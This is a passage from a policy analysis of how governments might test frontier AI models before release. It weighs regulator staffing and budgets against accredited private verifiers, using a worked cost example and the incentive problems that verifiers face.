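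In comments on a proposed American framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that a testing requirement binds only in proportion to the agency's capacity. If a law required approval for every release, and the regulator in the example received 48 models but could test only 24, the other 24 would have to wait or be released without a proper test.

Hiring people and building tests takes much longer than granting a legal power. The Federation of American Scientists expects its proposed body to need more than 18 months to reach full capacity. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have to wait 18 months for their powers. If Congress funded the evaluators on the day it passed the bill, they could be nearly ready when their powers began. If it waited until their powers began to fund them, the government could have too few testers for another year and a half.

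Transformer's objection is therefore a good reason to pass a law alongside the budget, but not to delay the budget. Staff hired early can test open-weight models and whatever developers agree to share. They can also find out how many person-weeks a test takes, which would give Obernolte a better basis for his figure.

### Public testers or accredited private ones

The United States is moving towards private auditors. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the plan as a self-regulatory framework. Besides the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, the companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*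 (Stan, 2026) reports. That article lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

Two of the three bills in Congress would also use private testers, though under government supervision. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which supports this approach, argues that detailed rules can't keep up with AI. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he calls instead for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for what happens in the real world. The regulator would accredit the verifiers and withdraw accreditation from those that did poor work.

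This approach has advantages. A private firm can pay engineers what they could earn elsewhere, hire people of any nationality and grow without waiting for a budget vote. It may also be freer from political pressure than a government office such as the American centre, some of whose leaders reportedly answer to the White House.

Competition is harder to achieve. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that at this scale government testing could be "faster and more independent" than a new industry of private assessors. A verifier with similar-sized contracts from all five would lose about a fifth of its income if one left, so it would have a strong reason to avoid upsetting any of them. A regulator could reduce this pressure by collecting the fees and assigning verifiers itself, but it couldn't create more customers.

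Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a scientific problem in which AI systems evolve faster than the methods for evaluating them. A market would not solve this problem either. Competing firms might develop better tests, but they might also keep those tests secret from one another, or find that developers prefer the verifier with the easiest tests. Accreditation would prevent this only if the regulator could tell a good test from a bad one.

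The regulator needs its own testers for that. Suppose private verifiers test all 24 releases in the worked example, and the regulator repeats the tests in one randomly chosen risk area for each release. The repeat tests take 144 person-weeks, or 3.4 person-years, instead of 17. The regulator saves about $7 million of its $30 million, before paying anyone to accredit the verifiers. It could save another $16 million by not building its own test suites, but then it would have to check the verifiers' work with the verifiers' own tests. Somebody also has to pay the verifiers, so the total cost of testing might well rise.

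The case for public testing is strongest for frontier models, because few companies develop them, the most dangerous tests may need classified information, and the government may have to act on a result that a company disputes. Private testing makes more sense for the thousands of products built on those models, because no public body could test them one by one.

Private verifiers could also help with frontier models when two or more releases arrive in the same fortnight. The regulator could contract in advance for a set number of days, choose the firm for each model and supply a test suite built by its own staff. In the worked example, 15 extra people for six fortnights would come to 180 person-weeks, or a little over four person-years. Even at twice the $350,000 that the example allows per employee, this would cost about $3 million a year.
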